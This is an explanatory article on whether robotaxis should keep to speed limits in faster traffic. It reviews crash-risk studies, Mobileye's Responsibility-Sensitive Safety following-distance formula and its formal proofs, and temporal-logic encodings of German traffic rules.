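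To see why, suppose speed has no effect on crash risk. Ordinary drivers' speeds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 mph, and estimates of crashed cars' speeds have random errors with a standard deviation of 6 mph. The estimated speeds of crashed cars then have a standard deviation of √(8² + 6²) = 10 mph, so they seem more varied than other cars' speeds even though they aren't. Dividing crashes by miles driven at each speed then produces a U-shaped curve from measurement error alone, in which cars 15 mph from the average appear to have 1.5 times their true crash rate and cars 30 mph away appear to have ten times.

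This could also explain why a 1990 study by Harkey, Robertson and Davis, which relied on police estimates of speed, found a U-shaped curve on urban roads even after leaving out crashes at intersections. Cirillo published a similar curve for interstates in 1968. It is closer to the robotaxi's situation than Solomon's, because Solomon excluded freeways. But Cirillo also used estimated speeds, and counted only crashes between vehicles going in the same direction, where a difference in speed is most likely to matter.

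### What case-control studies found

Later researchers compared each crashed car with cars that passed the same place without crashing, in the same direction and at a similar time of day. They measured the passing cars' speeds and reconstructed the crashed car's speed from physical evidence such as skid marks and damage.

Kloeden, Ponte and McLean (2001), in *Travelling speed and the risk of crash involvement on rural roads*, found that crash risk in South Australia rose with speed rather than following a U-shaped curve. Cars travelling 10 km/h (6 mph) above the average speed had more than twice the average risk of a crash that injured someone, and cars travelling 20 km/h above it had nearly six times the average risk. Slower cars had a lower risk than average. At 10 km/h below the average speed, the study's formula gives about half the average risk.

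Brenac, Perrin and colleagues (2015), in *Influence of Travelling Speed on the Risk of Injury Accident*, repeated the exercise in southern France with 52 crashed cars and 817 others. Their preferred model is

relative risk = exp(0.0512 × difference in speed in km/h)

By this calculation, a car doing 65 mph would have 0.29 times the risk of one doing 80 mph. The 95% confidence interval for the coefficient is wide, giving a range of about 0.14 to 0.62. The researchers acknowledge that reconstructed speeds can also be wrong.

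Neither formula clearly applies to the freeway example, partly because neither study was about American freeways. The Australian formula covers speeds only down to 10 km/h below the average, and a car doing 65 mph in 80 mph traffic is 24 km/h below it. That car is going 81% of the average speed, which is about what the slowest cars at each site were typically doing in the French data.

A more important gap is that Brenac and colleagues excluded cars that were overtaking or merging when they crashed, as Kloeden and colleagues had before them. If a driver swerved round a slow robotaxi and hit a third car, the studies would leave out both the robotaxi, which wasn't in the crash, and the driver who swerved, who was overtaking. The studies are therefore good evidence that going slower doesn't put the slow car itself in more danger on ordinary rural roads, but much weaker evidence about the danger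 it causes for others.

SWOV's *How do speed differences affect road safety?* reviews the newer research and concludes that slower drivers have neither a higher nor a lower crash risk than average. This is slightly less favourable to slow driving than the Australian result, but much more favourable than Solomon's.

### Why mixed speeds can look dangerous

SWOV also reports that roads with larger speed differences have more crashes, although the studies vary too much to say how many more. This would be true even if slow cars posed no danger to the cars near them, so it doesn't show that a car should keep up with traffic.

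In Elvik's model, a car 10 km/h above the average speed has 2.2 times the average rate of deaths, and a car 10 km/h below it has 0.45 times. Their rates add up to about 2.7, compared with 2 for a pair of cars at the average speed. Mixed speeds are more dangerous because the fast car adds more risk than the slow one removes, so speeding up the slow car would increase the total risk.

Crashes caused by the speed difference would add to this. In 1996, fewer than a third of all US crashes and only 5% of fatal ones involved two or more vehicles travelling in the same direction, according to a study cited by the Federal Highway Administration. Some of those happened because a car had stopped or was slowing to turn. The share is probably higher on freeways, which have no oncoming traffic or side roads, but speed differences between moving cars still seem to account for a small part of road deaths.

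### Evidence from automated cars

There is little research on automated cars that keep to the limit among drivers who don't. *Artificial Intelligence in Traffic Systems* (2024), a review, reports that people drive more aggressively when following automated vehicles, which could cause rear-end crashes however well the automated car drives. *Study on the Impacts of Hazardous Behaviors on Autonomous Vehicle Collision Rates* (2023) describes simulations in which most cars had a top speed of 30 km/h. A single car that went up to 45 km/h drove closer to other cars than normal, and one limited to 15 km/h stayed farther away. These results are relevant to the risk of hitting the car in front, but provide almost no evidence about impatient drivers behind.

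Waymo reports a low rate of injury-causing crashes, which is some evidence against the claim that keeping to the limit is very dangerous. If obeying the limit quadrupled a car's crash risk, as a naive reading of Solomon suggests it would when other traffic is 15 mph faster, the rest of Waymo's driving would have to be exceptionally good to make up for it. But Waymo has driven mostly on city streets, where traffic usually isn't much faster than the limit.

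To test this argument, we would need the rate of rear-end and lane-change crashes around robotaxis on fast freeways, including crashes that didn't involve them. No such figure seems to exist, and Waymo isn't adding to the data while its driverless freeway rides are paused.

### A bump from behind or a crash at 51 mph

Even if slower cars cause more crashes, those crashes might be much less harmful than the ones that extra speed causes.

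If a car doing 80 mph runs without braking into the back of a similar car doing 65, each car's speed changes by about 7.5 mph. If both cars instead brake for a stopped queue, the faster one is still doing 51 mph at the point where the slower one stops, as calculated earlier. If it hits a similar stationary car there, each car's speed changes by about 25 mph.

The Federal Highway Administration reports that, in crashes where at least one vehicle needed towing, 1% of occupants had serious injuries when their car's speed changed by 1–10 mph, and 11% did when it changed by 21–30 mph. At these rates, a driver who speeds up to avoid bumps from behind would have to avoid about eleven of them for every extra high-speed crash to keep serious injuries from increasing.

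This comparison probably understates the risk of driving slower. A bump at highway speed can push a car into another lane or a barrier, and a collision with a heavy truck would change the car's speed by nearly the full 15 mph. The serious-injury rate for a change that large is 2.6%, which lowers the required ratio to about four. Drivers swerving to avoid the car can also have worse crashes than the one they avoid. The calculation shows that counting conflicts, as Hauer's model does, isn't enough to justify driving at 80 mph, but it doesn't prove that 65 is safer, because we don't know how often either kind of crash would happen.

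### The right lane

The answer also depends on which lane the car is in. Traffic in the right lane is usually slower than 80, because that lane also carries trucks, slower drivers and people who have just joined the road. Suppose traffic there averages 70. With 1,000 cars an hour, the number coming up behind the robotaxi falls from three a minute to just over one.

Each encounter is also easier to handle when the difference in speed is small. A driver who comes up behind at 80 mph, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes gently at 2 m/s² uses up about 21 m of the gap before slowing to 65 mph. At 70 mph, the same driver uses less than 5 m. When traffic is only this much faster, the robotaxi can keep to the limit with little danger to anyone and has hardly any reason to go faster.

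A car doing 65 in the left lane is a bigger nuisance and possibly a bigger hazard, but it can avoid most of the conflict by moving right instead of speeding up. People who argue for matching traffic usually overlook this option and treat driving 65 or 80 in the left lane as the only choices.

### Merging

A car joining the freeway can't choose its lane and has to find a gap. If traffic in the right lane is doing 80, a car that merges at 65 needs about 21 m more space behind it than one that merges at 80, because the driver behind has to slow down. This matters only on a busy road, where the car may run out of ramp before it finds a suitable gap. It then has to stop and join from a standstill, which is far more dangerous than merging at 65.

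Merging into faster traffic is the best case for exceeding the limit. A few extra mph for a few seconds can let the car use an adequate gap, and it can slow down gradually once it is in the lane. Because the car speeds so briefly, it adds little of the risk that makes driving at 80 mph for an hour dangerous. Waymo's allowance for going slightly over the limit to change lanes follows the same reasoning, which doesn't justify matching 80 mph traffic for the rest of the trip.

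### Overtaking

Suppose the robotaxi is behind a truck going 60 mph and needs to gain 75 m on it to pass safely. At 65 mph this takes 34 seconds, and cars going 80 mph in the left lane gain 225 m on the robotaxi in that time. At 80 mph the pass takes 8 seconds. The faster pass causes fewer conflicts, but the robotaxi doesn't have to pass at all. Staying behind the truck for ten miles adds 46 seconds compared with driving at 65 mph.

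Overtaking on a two-lane road is harder because the car has to use the oncoming lane. A car needs about 9 seconds at 55 mph to gain 60 m on a vehicle doing 40 mph, and a little over 5 seconds at 65 mph, ignoring acceleration time. If an oncoming car appears unexpectedly when the overtaking car is nearly past, exceeding the limit to finish may be the safest option left.

However, an exception for emergencies works only if the software ignores the extra speed when it decides whether to overtake. If it counts on that speed, it will start overtaking in smaller gaps, and there will be no margin left when something goes wrong.

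### Koopman's objection

Philip Koopman, who researches autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, agrees that the posted limit isn't always the right speed. But he told Sherwood News that a speeding robot isn't comparable to a speeding person, because an autonomous car doesn't face a ticket or jail if it breaks the law or hurts someone. He questioned whether we want computers to "make the decision to put other lives at risk".

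Companies face lawsuits, fines and the loss of permits, which may deter them more effectively than a $200 ticket deters a driver. If so, Koopman has found a gap in the law that legislators could close, rather than a permanent reason why computers mustn't speed. But his objection is strong while penalties for companies are uncertain. A company that permits speeding decides for thousands of cars at once, rather than for one trip as a driver does, and it gains from shorter trips while people outside the cars bear part of the risk.

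Using the speed of traffic as the standard is also a problem because autonomous cars are part of the traffic and affect its speed. Speed limits set at the 85th percentile, the speed that 85% of drivers don't exceed, have a similar problem. Safe Routes California's *Reducing Speeding-Related Crashes*, which summarises a study by the US transport safety board, warns that raising limits to this speed can make people drive faster, which raises the 85th percentile again. A large fleet of robotaxis that matched speeding drivers could also help keep speeds high. A fleet that kept to the limit would slow some of the drivers behind it, as in the simulations by Searson and colleagues. Even if one car is safer at 80 today, letting every car drive at 80 might be a mistake.

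### Official advice on exceptions

The Law Commission of England and Wales and its Scottish counterpart asked in a joint 2018 consultation whether an automated driving system should ever be allowed to exceed the speed limit within the tolerances that police already accepted for human drivers. Some respondents favoured limited exceptions, and others favoured none. The question was narrower than whether cars should keep up with traffic, because those tolerances are only a few mph and wouldn't allow 80 mph in a 65 mph zone.

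*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon et al., 2020), an expert report for the European Commission, treats traffic rules as a means to safety. It recommends working out when governments should change a rule, when an automated vehicle may justifiably break it, and when the vehicle should hand the decision to a human. Handing over the decision doesn't help in a robotaxi with no driver, and it may be too slow for a car halfway through a merge.

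A government could change the rule to let robotaxis exceed the limit while merging by, say, 5 mph for ten seconds. Engineers could build that into the software, and regulators could check compliance using the car's records. Permission to match traffic is much harder to justify because it sets no maximum speed. If everyone else speeds up to 90 mph, the robotaxi is allowed to do the same.

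## Safe following distance as a formal limit

Software can check a speed limit by comparing it with the car's speed, but the rule about following distance is vaguer. Drivers must leave enough room to stop, which depends on their speed, their brakes, the road surface and what the car in front does. Engineers need a formula for calculating this distance before they can make the rule a hard constraint.

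The best-known formula for safe following distance is part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules proposed in 2017 by Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems. RSS also covers lane changes, junctions and pedestrians, but following distance is the simplest case and shows how the other rules work.

### The duty of care

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) begin *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* by arguing against mileage as a test of safety. They think the public will accept at most one death per billion hours of automated driving, a thousandth of the human rate. Demonstrating that would take about 30 billion miles, which would have to be driven again after any change to the planning software. Waymo's 270 million miles are enough to compare its injury-causing crashes with those of human drivers, but they are less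 than a hundredth of the distance this target requires.

The alternative is to prove that the software's decisions are safe. Nobody can prove that a car will never be in a crash, because a car with traffic on every side can't stop the others from driving into it. RSS therefore has a narrower goal, which is that the car should never cause a crash. The idea comes from the duty of care in tort law, under which people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. The paper turns this duty into five rules:

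1. Don't hit the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on your right of way.
4. Be careful where you can't see far.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

### The minimum distance

The formula for the first rule describes a bad moment on a single-lane road. The front car brakes hard just as the rear car is accelerating. The rear car takes a moment to respond and then brakes more gently than the front car. The distance is safe if the rear car still stops in time. The symbols are:

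- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the rear and front cars
- ρ (rho), the rear car's response time
- a, the hardest the rear car may accelerate during that time
- b_min, the least braking the rear car must then apply
- b_max, the hardest braking the rear car has to allow for from the front car

While responding, the rear car covers v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + ρ·a. It then needs (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) to stop. The front car stops in v_f²/(2·b_max), which gives the rear car that much extra room. The minimum distance between the two bumpers is therefore

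v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

or zero if this is negative.

Suppose both cars are doing 20 m/s (45 mph), with ρ = 1 s, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car travels 21 m and speeds up to 22 m/s before it brakes, then travels another 60.5 m while braking. The front car stops in 25 m. The minimum distance is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m, or about 2.8 seconds of driving at 20 m/s.

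### Proper response and blame

In RSS, the danger threshold is the moment when the distance becomes unsafe. Before that moment, the rear car may speed up or slow down within ordinary limits. Its proper response after the threshold is to start braking at b_min or harder within the response time ρ, and to keep braking until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. In the example, P(s) shrinks one second after the threshold to the actions that brake at 4 m/s² or harder.

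A similar formula covers sideways distance. Two cars side by side in neighbouring lanes are too close lengthwise, but that is harmless until one moves towards the other. RSS therefore counts a situation as dangerous only when both distances are unsafe, and the proper response depends on which became unsafe last. A car that drifts towards its neighbour must stop drifting, and a car that closes in from behind must brake.

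A car is to blame for a crash if it didn't make its proper response. If a driver cuts in recklessly and the car behind can't stop, the driver who cut in is to blame. The car behind must still brake or swerve if that would prevent the crash without breaking its duties to anyone else.

RSS does not require a car to speed up for someone approaching from behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues left out this requirement on purpose, because it could force the car to accelerate for the driver behind and brake for the driver in front at the same time. Without it, the software can work out a limit on acceleration for each nearby car separately and apply the strictest. Under RSS, a robotaxi doing 65 mph is also not to blame if a driver doing 80 hits it from behind.

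### How the numbers affect road capacity

Following distance limits how many cars a lane can carry. In the example, a 5 m car and the gap ahead of it take up 61.5 m of road. At 20 m/s, 72,000 m of traffic passes a fixed point in an hour, so the lane carries 72,000 / 61.5, or about 1,170 cars an hour. With b_min = 6, the following distance falls to about 36 m and the lane carries about 1,740 cars an hour.

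| Change to the example | Minimum distance | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5 m | 1,170 |
| b_min = 6 m/s² | 36.3 m | 1,740 |
| b_min = 8 m/s² | 26.3 m | 2,300 |
| ρ = 0.3 s | 34.1 m | 1,840 |
| No upper bound on b_max | 81.5 m | 830 |

None of these changes improves the car's brakes. If the car can brake at 6 m/s² whenever it has to, the shorter distance is just as safe and the lane carries almost 50% more traffic. If worn tyres limit it to 4 m/s², 36 m is 20 m too short. With no upper bound on b_max, the car must allow for the front car stopping instantly, as if it had hit a wall. This is the most cautious setting, and it cuts the lane's capacity by more than a quarter.

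Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and want regulators to resolve it by setting the numbers. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), which defends RSS, describes these numbers as a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness".

The example's numbers would be hard to impose on a busy highway. At 30 m/s (67 mph), they give a minimum distance of 103 m, which allows about 1,000 cars an hour. The 2017 paper notes that people at this speed often follow at much less than 45 m, and even 45 m allows 2,160 cars an hour. If a single robotaxi left 103 m, other drivers would also move into the gap, and the robotaxi would have to drop back each time.

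Researchers disagree about what RSS does to traffic. *A Right-of-Way Based Strategy to Implement Safe and Efficient Driving* (2019) calls its effect on traffic efficiency unsatisfactory. In *Vision Zero* (2018), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua argue that cars can follow RSS without slowing traffic, but this depends on the parameters, as the table shows. Their proposal is for cars with human drivers. Automatic emergency braking usually waits until a crash is a second or two away at the current speeds, so it may not react when one car follows another a few centimetres behind at almost the same speed. An RSS system would brake gently as soon as the distance became unsafe. They estimate that this could prevent about 99% of front-to-rear crashes, but they base the estimate on an assumed failure rate of 1%, not on a trial.

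The formula also gives a reason to cap speed on crowded highways. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the required gap grows faster than speed does, and a full lane carries fewer cars an hour as they go faster. If every car kept its RSS distance, a full lane with the example's numbers would carry about 1,020 cars an hour at 65 mph, roughly a tenth more than the 920 it would carry at 80.

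### What the proof covers

The proof for the single-lane case is short. If b_min is smaller than b_max, the gap between the cars is smallest either at the start or when both have stopped, and the formula leaves room at both moments. A rear car that starts at a safe distance therefore can't hit the front car during its proper response. The rear car ends that response either stopped or at a safe distance again, so the same reasoning applies each time the gap becomes unsafe during the trip.

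This strong guarantee holds only if the front car does not reverse or brake harder than b_max. The rear car must also know both speeds and the gap, respond within ρ and brake at b_min or harder. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove that no collisions happen if every road user follows all the RSS rules, a result they call "utopia".

Mobileye's researchers did these proofs by hand. Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, found that some were only sketches, and they found a few inconsistencies when they made the definitions more precise. They also replaced the assumption that every car always knows the others' exact speeds with delayed observations. They then looked for software that could check the result automatically, but none of the nine tools they considered could express the problem.

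Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, succeeded with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems in which software makes decisions about continuous motion. Their model lets the rear car choose any acceleration that RSS permits, so the proof covers every controller that stays within the rules. The central step is to show that the rules preserve this inequality, where x_r and x_f are the cars' positions:

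x_r + v_r²/(2·b_min) ≤ x_f + v_f²/(2·b_max)

The left side is where the rear car would stop if it braked at b_min, and the right side is where the front car would stop if it braked at b_max. As long as the inequality holds, the rear car can stop behind the front one.

Strauss and Mitsch also proved that the distance is the smallest that works. If the gap is any shorter, some permitted behaviour leads to a collision. This minimum is for the worst case, in which the front car brakes at its limit while the rear car is still accelerating. Most near misses are less extreme, so the proof is compatible with *ScenePilot* (2026), which argues that RSS can overestimate the distance needed to avoid a crash.

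The machine-checked proof also covers cars driving towards each other on a narrow road. Both have to stop, so the gap between them must cover both stopping distances, which total 163 m with the example's numbers. The proof doesn't cover sideways movement, which is harder to model because a car can reverse its sideways direction without stopping first. It doesn't model tyre friction either.

The researchers then converted the model into Python and tested it in simulation, with a monitor derived from the proof. One test used a faulty controller that kept accelerating for one step after it should have started braking. The monitor raised an alarm at that step, when a proper response would still have prevented the crash. In another test, cars driving towards each other stopped much farther apart when ρ was 6 seconds than when it was 1 second. These tests show the monitor can catch a controller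 that breaks the rules. They provide little evidence about real brakes and tyres, because the simulated cars moved according to the same simple equations as the proof.

### Unequal brakes and slippery roads

The original formula requires b_min to be smaller than b_max. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) showed that it can otherwise give too short a distance. Suppose an automated car follows a heavy truck at 20 m/s, and its software takes account of the truck's weak brakes to shorten the gap. The truck can brake at only 4 m/s² and the car at 8 m/s². With the other numbers unchanged, the formula gives a minimum distance of 1.25 m. The car's calculated stopping point is behind the truck's, but the car would hit the truck partway through braking. It needs 7.5 m. Koopman and colleagues added a term for this case. Software can also avoid the problem by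 never setting b_max below b_min, but the car then leaves more room behind trucks than necessary.

Ice is a bigger problem. If both cars in the example are on the same ice and can neither brake nor accelerate at more than 1 m/s², the minimum distance is 41 m. This is less than on the dry road because the front car now takes as long to stop as the rear one. But if the front car's tyres are on a cleared strip where it can still brake at 8 m/s², the minimum distance rises to 216 m. A difference of a few centimetres in where the tyres run can therefore change the minimum distance fivefold. Koopman and colleagues calculated that, at 25 m/s with a half-second response, the distance ranges from about 40 m when both cars have good grip to about 695 m when only the rear car is on ice. Hills, bends, wet brakes and worn tyres add further uncertainty.

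A car that always left room for the worst case would be impractical on a summer day. Koopman and colleagues therefore propose dividing the operational design domain into many small ones, such as flat dry highway or a bridge near freezing, each with its own bounds on braking. The proof holds within each small domain, but the car may misidentify which one it is in. The software can judge this from the weather, the map and recent events. On a freezing day, for example, it could switch to the icy settings before a bridge even if it hasn't detected ice.

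This makes the uncertainty easier to manage but doesn't remove it. If the software mistakes black ice for wet asphalt, the proof doesn't cover the actual road conditions. *VLM-CASE* (2026) takes a similar approach with a continuous adjustment. It replaces b_min with the braking that the estimated road friction allows, so the required distance grows as the road gets more slippery. This method also depends on estimating the surface correctly.

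### Sensor errors and hidden road users

The formula uses the front car's speed and position as if the software knew them exactly. Small measurement errors have a modest effect. If the front car is doing 18 m/s when the software measures 20, the rear car needs 4.75 m more than the formula gives. But if the software doesn't detect the front car at all, the formula sets no limit.

Mobileye handles sensing uncertainty separately from RSS, by requiring that at least two independent sensing systems can detect each object. Other researchers have built the uncertainty into the following distance. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes a version of RSS called PURSS that tolerates errors in position and object recognition. *VLM-CASE* adds a margin that grows with speed and disappears when visibility is perfect. Extra distance helps when the view of a car is blurred, but not when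 the software has missed the car entirely.

Delay has a similar effect to a sensor error. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to cars that do some of their computing on remote machines. The time spent sending data back and forth has to count towards the response time ρ, and in the example each extra tenth of a second adds 3.3 m to the minimum distance.

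Road users hidden from every sensor are harder to deal with. Under RSS, the car must allow for a vehicle behind every obstruction, but only one moving at a reasonable speed. Without that limit, a car could never pull out past a building, since something might always be coming fast enough to hit it. The same reasoning lets the car drive as if a child behind a parked van won't run out. Koopman and colleagues agree that treating every parked car as if it hid a child would bring traffic to a standstill, but they want the car to slow down when there is specific evidence of risk, such as children nearby or a ball rolling into the road. This seems the better rule, because the chance of a child running out varies widely from street to street.

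Another hidden hazard is a stationary car that comes into view when the car in front swerves round it at the last moment. RSS lets the rear car assume that the driver ahead was keeping a safe distance from whatever was in front. If that assumption is wrong, whether the rear car can stop in time depends on its gap to the car ahead. A rear car travelling at 20 m/s that takes a second to respond and then brakes as hard as it can, at 8 m/s², needs 45 m to stop. With the gap of 56.5 m it stops in time, but with the gap of 36 m it hits the stationary car at about 17 mph, even with the extra 5 m that the swerving car took up.

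### Crashes without blame

In that last crash, people in both cars are hurt even though the rear car followed RSS and is not to blame. The swerving driver broke the rules but wasn't in the collision, and by the 2017 paper's own account, responsibility for the crash is unclear.

The paper's rules for pedestrians raise the same issue. If someone steps onto a crossing against a red light when an approaching car is already too close to stop, the car is not responsible. A person standing in a residential street gets a safety zone with a radius of only 50 cm. The paper gets this figure by assuming that the person might accelerate towards the car for half a second and would then stop, but a small child might well keep going.

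Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* defends formal definitions of blame and proper response by arguing that both were previously matters of opinion. Hasuo adds that a clear boundary protects manufacturers from unpredictable liability, which might otherwise keep them from selling automated cars. These are good reasons to have a precise rule, but they don't make freedom from blame a good measure of safety. A court may also reject Mobileye's definition of responsibility.

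The strongest reply to the criticism is that RSS requires a car to do more than avoid legal blame. Its fifth rule requires the car to avoid crashes that others would cause, if it can do so without causing another. How much this helps depends on how well the software finds safe evasive manoeuvres. The proof doesn't measure that, so a regulator also needs crash rates, which do.

Blame also depends on which model of a careful driver is used for comparison. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) checks whether the car under test is at fault in a simulated crash by replacing that car with a reference driver and running the scenario again. The study uses three reference drivers so that its verdicts don't rest on one definition of careful driving. The main one is a model connected with the UN regulation on automated lane keeping, and RSS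 is only a secondary check. The main model brakes gradually as risk rises, much as people do, whereas RSS switches abruptly from safe to unsafe.

### Who chooses the numbers

Mobileye wrote the formula and sells systems that could use it. Shorter distances would make those systems quicker and less annoying to other drivers, and a narrow definition of blame would reduce the company's liability. Some of the outside research also has ties to the company. Intel, which then owned Mobileye, funded the work by Koopman and colleagues and employed one of them. *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, by Hassanin, Wang and colleagues, has a co-author who works at Intel Labs. But Koopman and colleagues still published the problem with unequal brakes, and anyone can check the formula, which would be much harder to do with a distance that a neural network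 had learned from traffic.

The main attempt to avoid leaving the choice to one company is IEEE 2846, a standard published in April 2022 by the international engineering association IEEE (2022). It sets out which assumptions about other road users a safety model for automated driving must consider. For example, a driver following another car has to allow for it braking, and IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) raises the question of whether a car should expect a pedestrian to jump sideways into the road without warning. The standard applies to other safety models as well as RSS.

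The standard doesn't set the values, so two companies could both allow for braking by the car in front and choose very different values of b_max. The working group's page, IEEE's *WG*, says the standard also excludes errors in perception and prediction and doesn't guarantee overall safety. A companion guide, IEEE 3321, came out in April 2025 and describes ways to choose and check the values, but a regulator that wants a minimum following distance still has to set b_max itself. In May 2026, IEEE (2026) announced an amendment to the standard that adds more scenarios and kinds of road user.

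Researchers can get values from recordings of human driving. Hasuo cites a calibration study by Xu, Wang and Wu (2020) for a response time of 0.3 s and the same accelerations as in the example above. These values give the 34 m distance in the table. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024) lists other refinements, including a calibration for cars that cut in and a strategy that keeps an extra gap to allow for human mistakes. It also warns that an extension called RSS+, which acts earlier to reduce risk, can make a car too cautious. *SafeCast* (2025), which uses RSS in a traffic prediction system, estimates acceleration and braking limits from the recent movements of surrounding vehicles but fixes the response time on highways at 0.8 s.

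Recordings are a good guide to ordinary driving, but most contain few emergencies, which b_max has to cover. If the hardest braking in a set of recordings is 5 m/s² and the software uses this as b_max, the minimum distance in the example falls from 56.5 to 41.5 m, which would suit other drivers better. But if the front car then brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car does no more than RSS requires, the rear car hits it at about 24 mph.

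## Writing traffic law as formulas a computer can check

The rule for following distance can be written as one inequality, but many traffic rules concern the order in which things happen. Drivers must signal before changing lanes and stop at a stop sign before entering the junction. To check rules like these, software has to examine a whole trajectory or recording instead of a single moment.

### Statements about time

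Temporal logic is a formal language for such rules. It combines statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "the indicator is on", using "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", which logicians write as an arrow. It also has operators that refer to other moments. "Always p" means that p is true now and at every later moment. "Eventually p" means that p is true now or at some later moment, and "p until q" means that p stays true up to a moment when q is true.

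The simplest version, linear temporal logic, has only the order of events. Metric temporal logic adds durations, so a rule can include "within 3 seconds". Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, use it for the German stop-sign rule, which in words becomes:

always (the car crosses the line at a stop sign, with no working traffic light → at some earlier moment, it began 3 seconds of standing still with the line in front of it)

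Each phrase needs a definition. The line is "in front" only if it is less than 1 m away, and "standing still" means moving at no more than 0.1 m/s. A driver who stops 1.5 m short of the line, waits five seconds and then drives on therefore breaks the formula, though few police officers would object. The researchers also chose the 3 seconds themselves.

### A score instead of a yes or no

Signal temporal logic applies the same operators to measured quantities such as speed, and it can show by how much a car kept or broke a rule as well as whether it did. Under the rule "always v ≤ 30", a car with speed readings of 28, 31, 33 and 29 mph has margins, calculated as 30 − v, of 2, −1, −3 and 1. An "always" rule must hold at every reading, so the score for the whole drive is the lowest margin, −3. Logicians call this score the robustness. For "eventually", the score is the highest margin.

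The score lets a planner tell a trajectory that breaks the limit by 1 mph from one that breaks it by 3, whereas a yes-or-no check would report only that both broke it. Manas and colleagues note in their survey that this helps with rules such as keeping a "sufficient" distance, where the margin is more informative than a yes or no. The score also shows how much measurement error it would take to change the result. With a score of −3, the car was speeding even if every reading was 2 mph too high, but with a score of +0.5, an error of 1 mph could reverse the result.

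The score doesn't depend on duration, so a car that reaches 33 mph for a second gets the same −3 as one that does 33 mph for an hour. Combining rules is also awkward because the margins can be in different units. If a car is 3 mph over the limit and 2 m too close to the car in front, which margin is lowest depends on whether the engineer measures distance in metres or feet.

A planner can use the formula as a hard constraint or as a soft one, in which case a negative score gives the size of the violation.

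### Adding an exception

Suppose a government lets cars exceed the limit by 5 mph while merging. The rule becomes:

always ((not merging → v ≤ 30) and (merging → v ≤ 35))

If the car is merging at the second and third readings, the margins are 2, 4, 2 and 1, and the score rises from −3 to 1. If it has finished merging by the third reading, the third margin is −3 again and the car has broken the rule.

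Limiting the exception to ten seconds takes another clause, such as "always (v > 30 → eventually, within 10 seconds, v ≤ 30)". Formulas like this can have loopholes that are easy to miss. Here, a car could comply by slowing to 30 for an instant every ten seconds and then speeding up again.

Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, describe a general method for handling exceptions. They split each rule into a condition and a required behaviour, then add an "and not" clause to the condition for every exception in the law. The German ban on passing on the right has exceptions for diverging lanes, acceleration lanes, dense traffic, and built-up areas away from motorways. Each exception also needs a definition. They found no official figure for dense traffic that a car could use, so their tests treat traffic as dense, and passing on the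 right as legal, when at least eight other vehicles are within 20 m.

### Two definitions of impeding traffic

Under German law, nobody may drive so slowly that they impede traffic without good reason. Someone writing this as a formula has to decide what to compare the car's speed with, how big the difference must be and what counts as a good reason.

In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues say a car impedes traffic if it is driving at least 15 m/s (34 mph) below the fastest speed that would be legal and safe, and no slow vehicle is holding it up. Some German motorways have no speed limit, so the researchers use 36.66 m/s (82 mph) there instead. Esterle and colleagues describe another definition, from earlier work by Decastro and colleagues, which compares the car's speed with the average speed of the vehicles around it.

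The choice of definition matters for the car doing 65 mph in 80 mph traffic. If the limit is 65, the car isn't impeding anyone under the first definition, because it is going as fast as it legally can. It could slow to about 32 mph on an open road and still comply. Under the second definition, it impedes traffic if the threshold is below 15 mph. By choosing one definition over the other, a programmer could decide without noticing whether a car should keep up with speeding traffic.

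German law also forbids drivers from going too fast to keep constant control of the vehicle, and three research groups have interpreted this rule differently. Esterle and colleagues take loss of control to mean that the tyres can't supply the force the car needs. Maierhofer and colleagues require, among other things, that the car can stop within the distance it can see. *TR2MTL* (Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, 2024) replaces the phrase about constant control with a requirement to stay below the maximum speed limit.

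In fog, on a straight, dry road with a 65 mph limit and 50 m of visibility, the first and third versions allow 65 mph. The second allows about 45 mph, assuming a one-second reaction and braking at 7 m/s². Only the second version covers the danger most people would think of first. The third adds nothing to the existing speed limit.

Court rulings can reduce the guesswork in turning vague legal terms into numbers. Drivers in Germany may overtake only if they are going "substantially" faster than the other vehicle, and a court has set the minimum difference for trucks at 10 km/h. Esterle and colleagues found no figure for cars, so they used 10 km/h for them too.

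### How often drivers break the formulas

Both papers by Maierhofer and colleagues come from Matthias Althoff's research group at the Technical University of Munich, which has published some of the most detailed formalisations of traffic law. The group extracts a rule from statutes and court decisions, restates it precisely in ordinary language so that lawyers can check it, defines the terms, and then writes the formula. The motorway paper presents nine rules this way. The group tested eight of them on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, most filmed by drone over German motorways.

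| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Safe distance | 62.9% |
| Speed limit | 77.9% |
| No unnecessary braking | 94.9% |
| No illegal passing on the right | 99.2% |
| Not impeding traffic | 99.8% |
| All eight rules | 36.6% |

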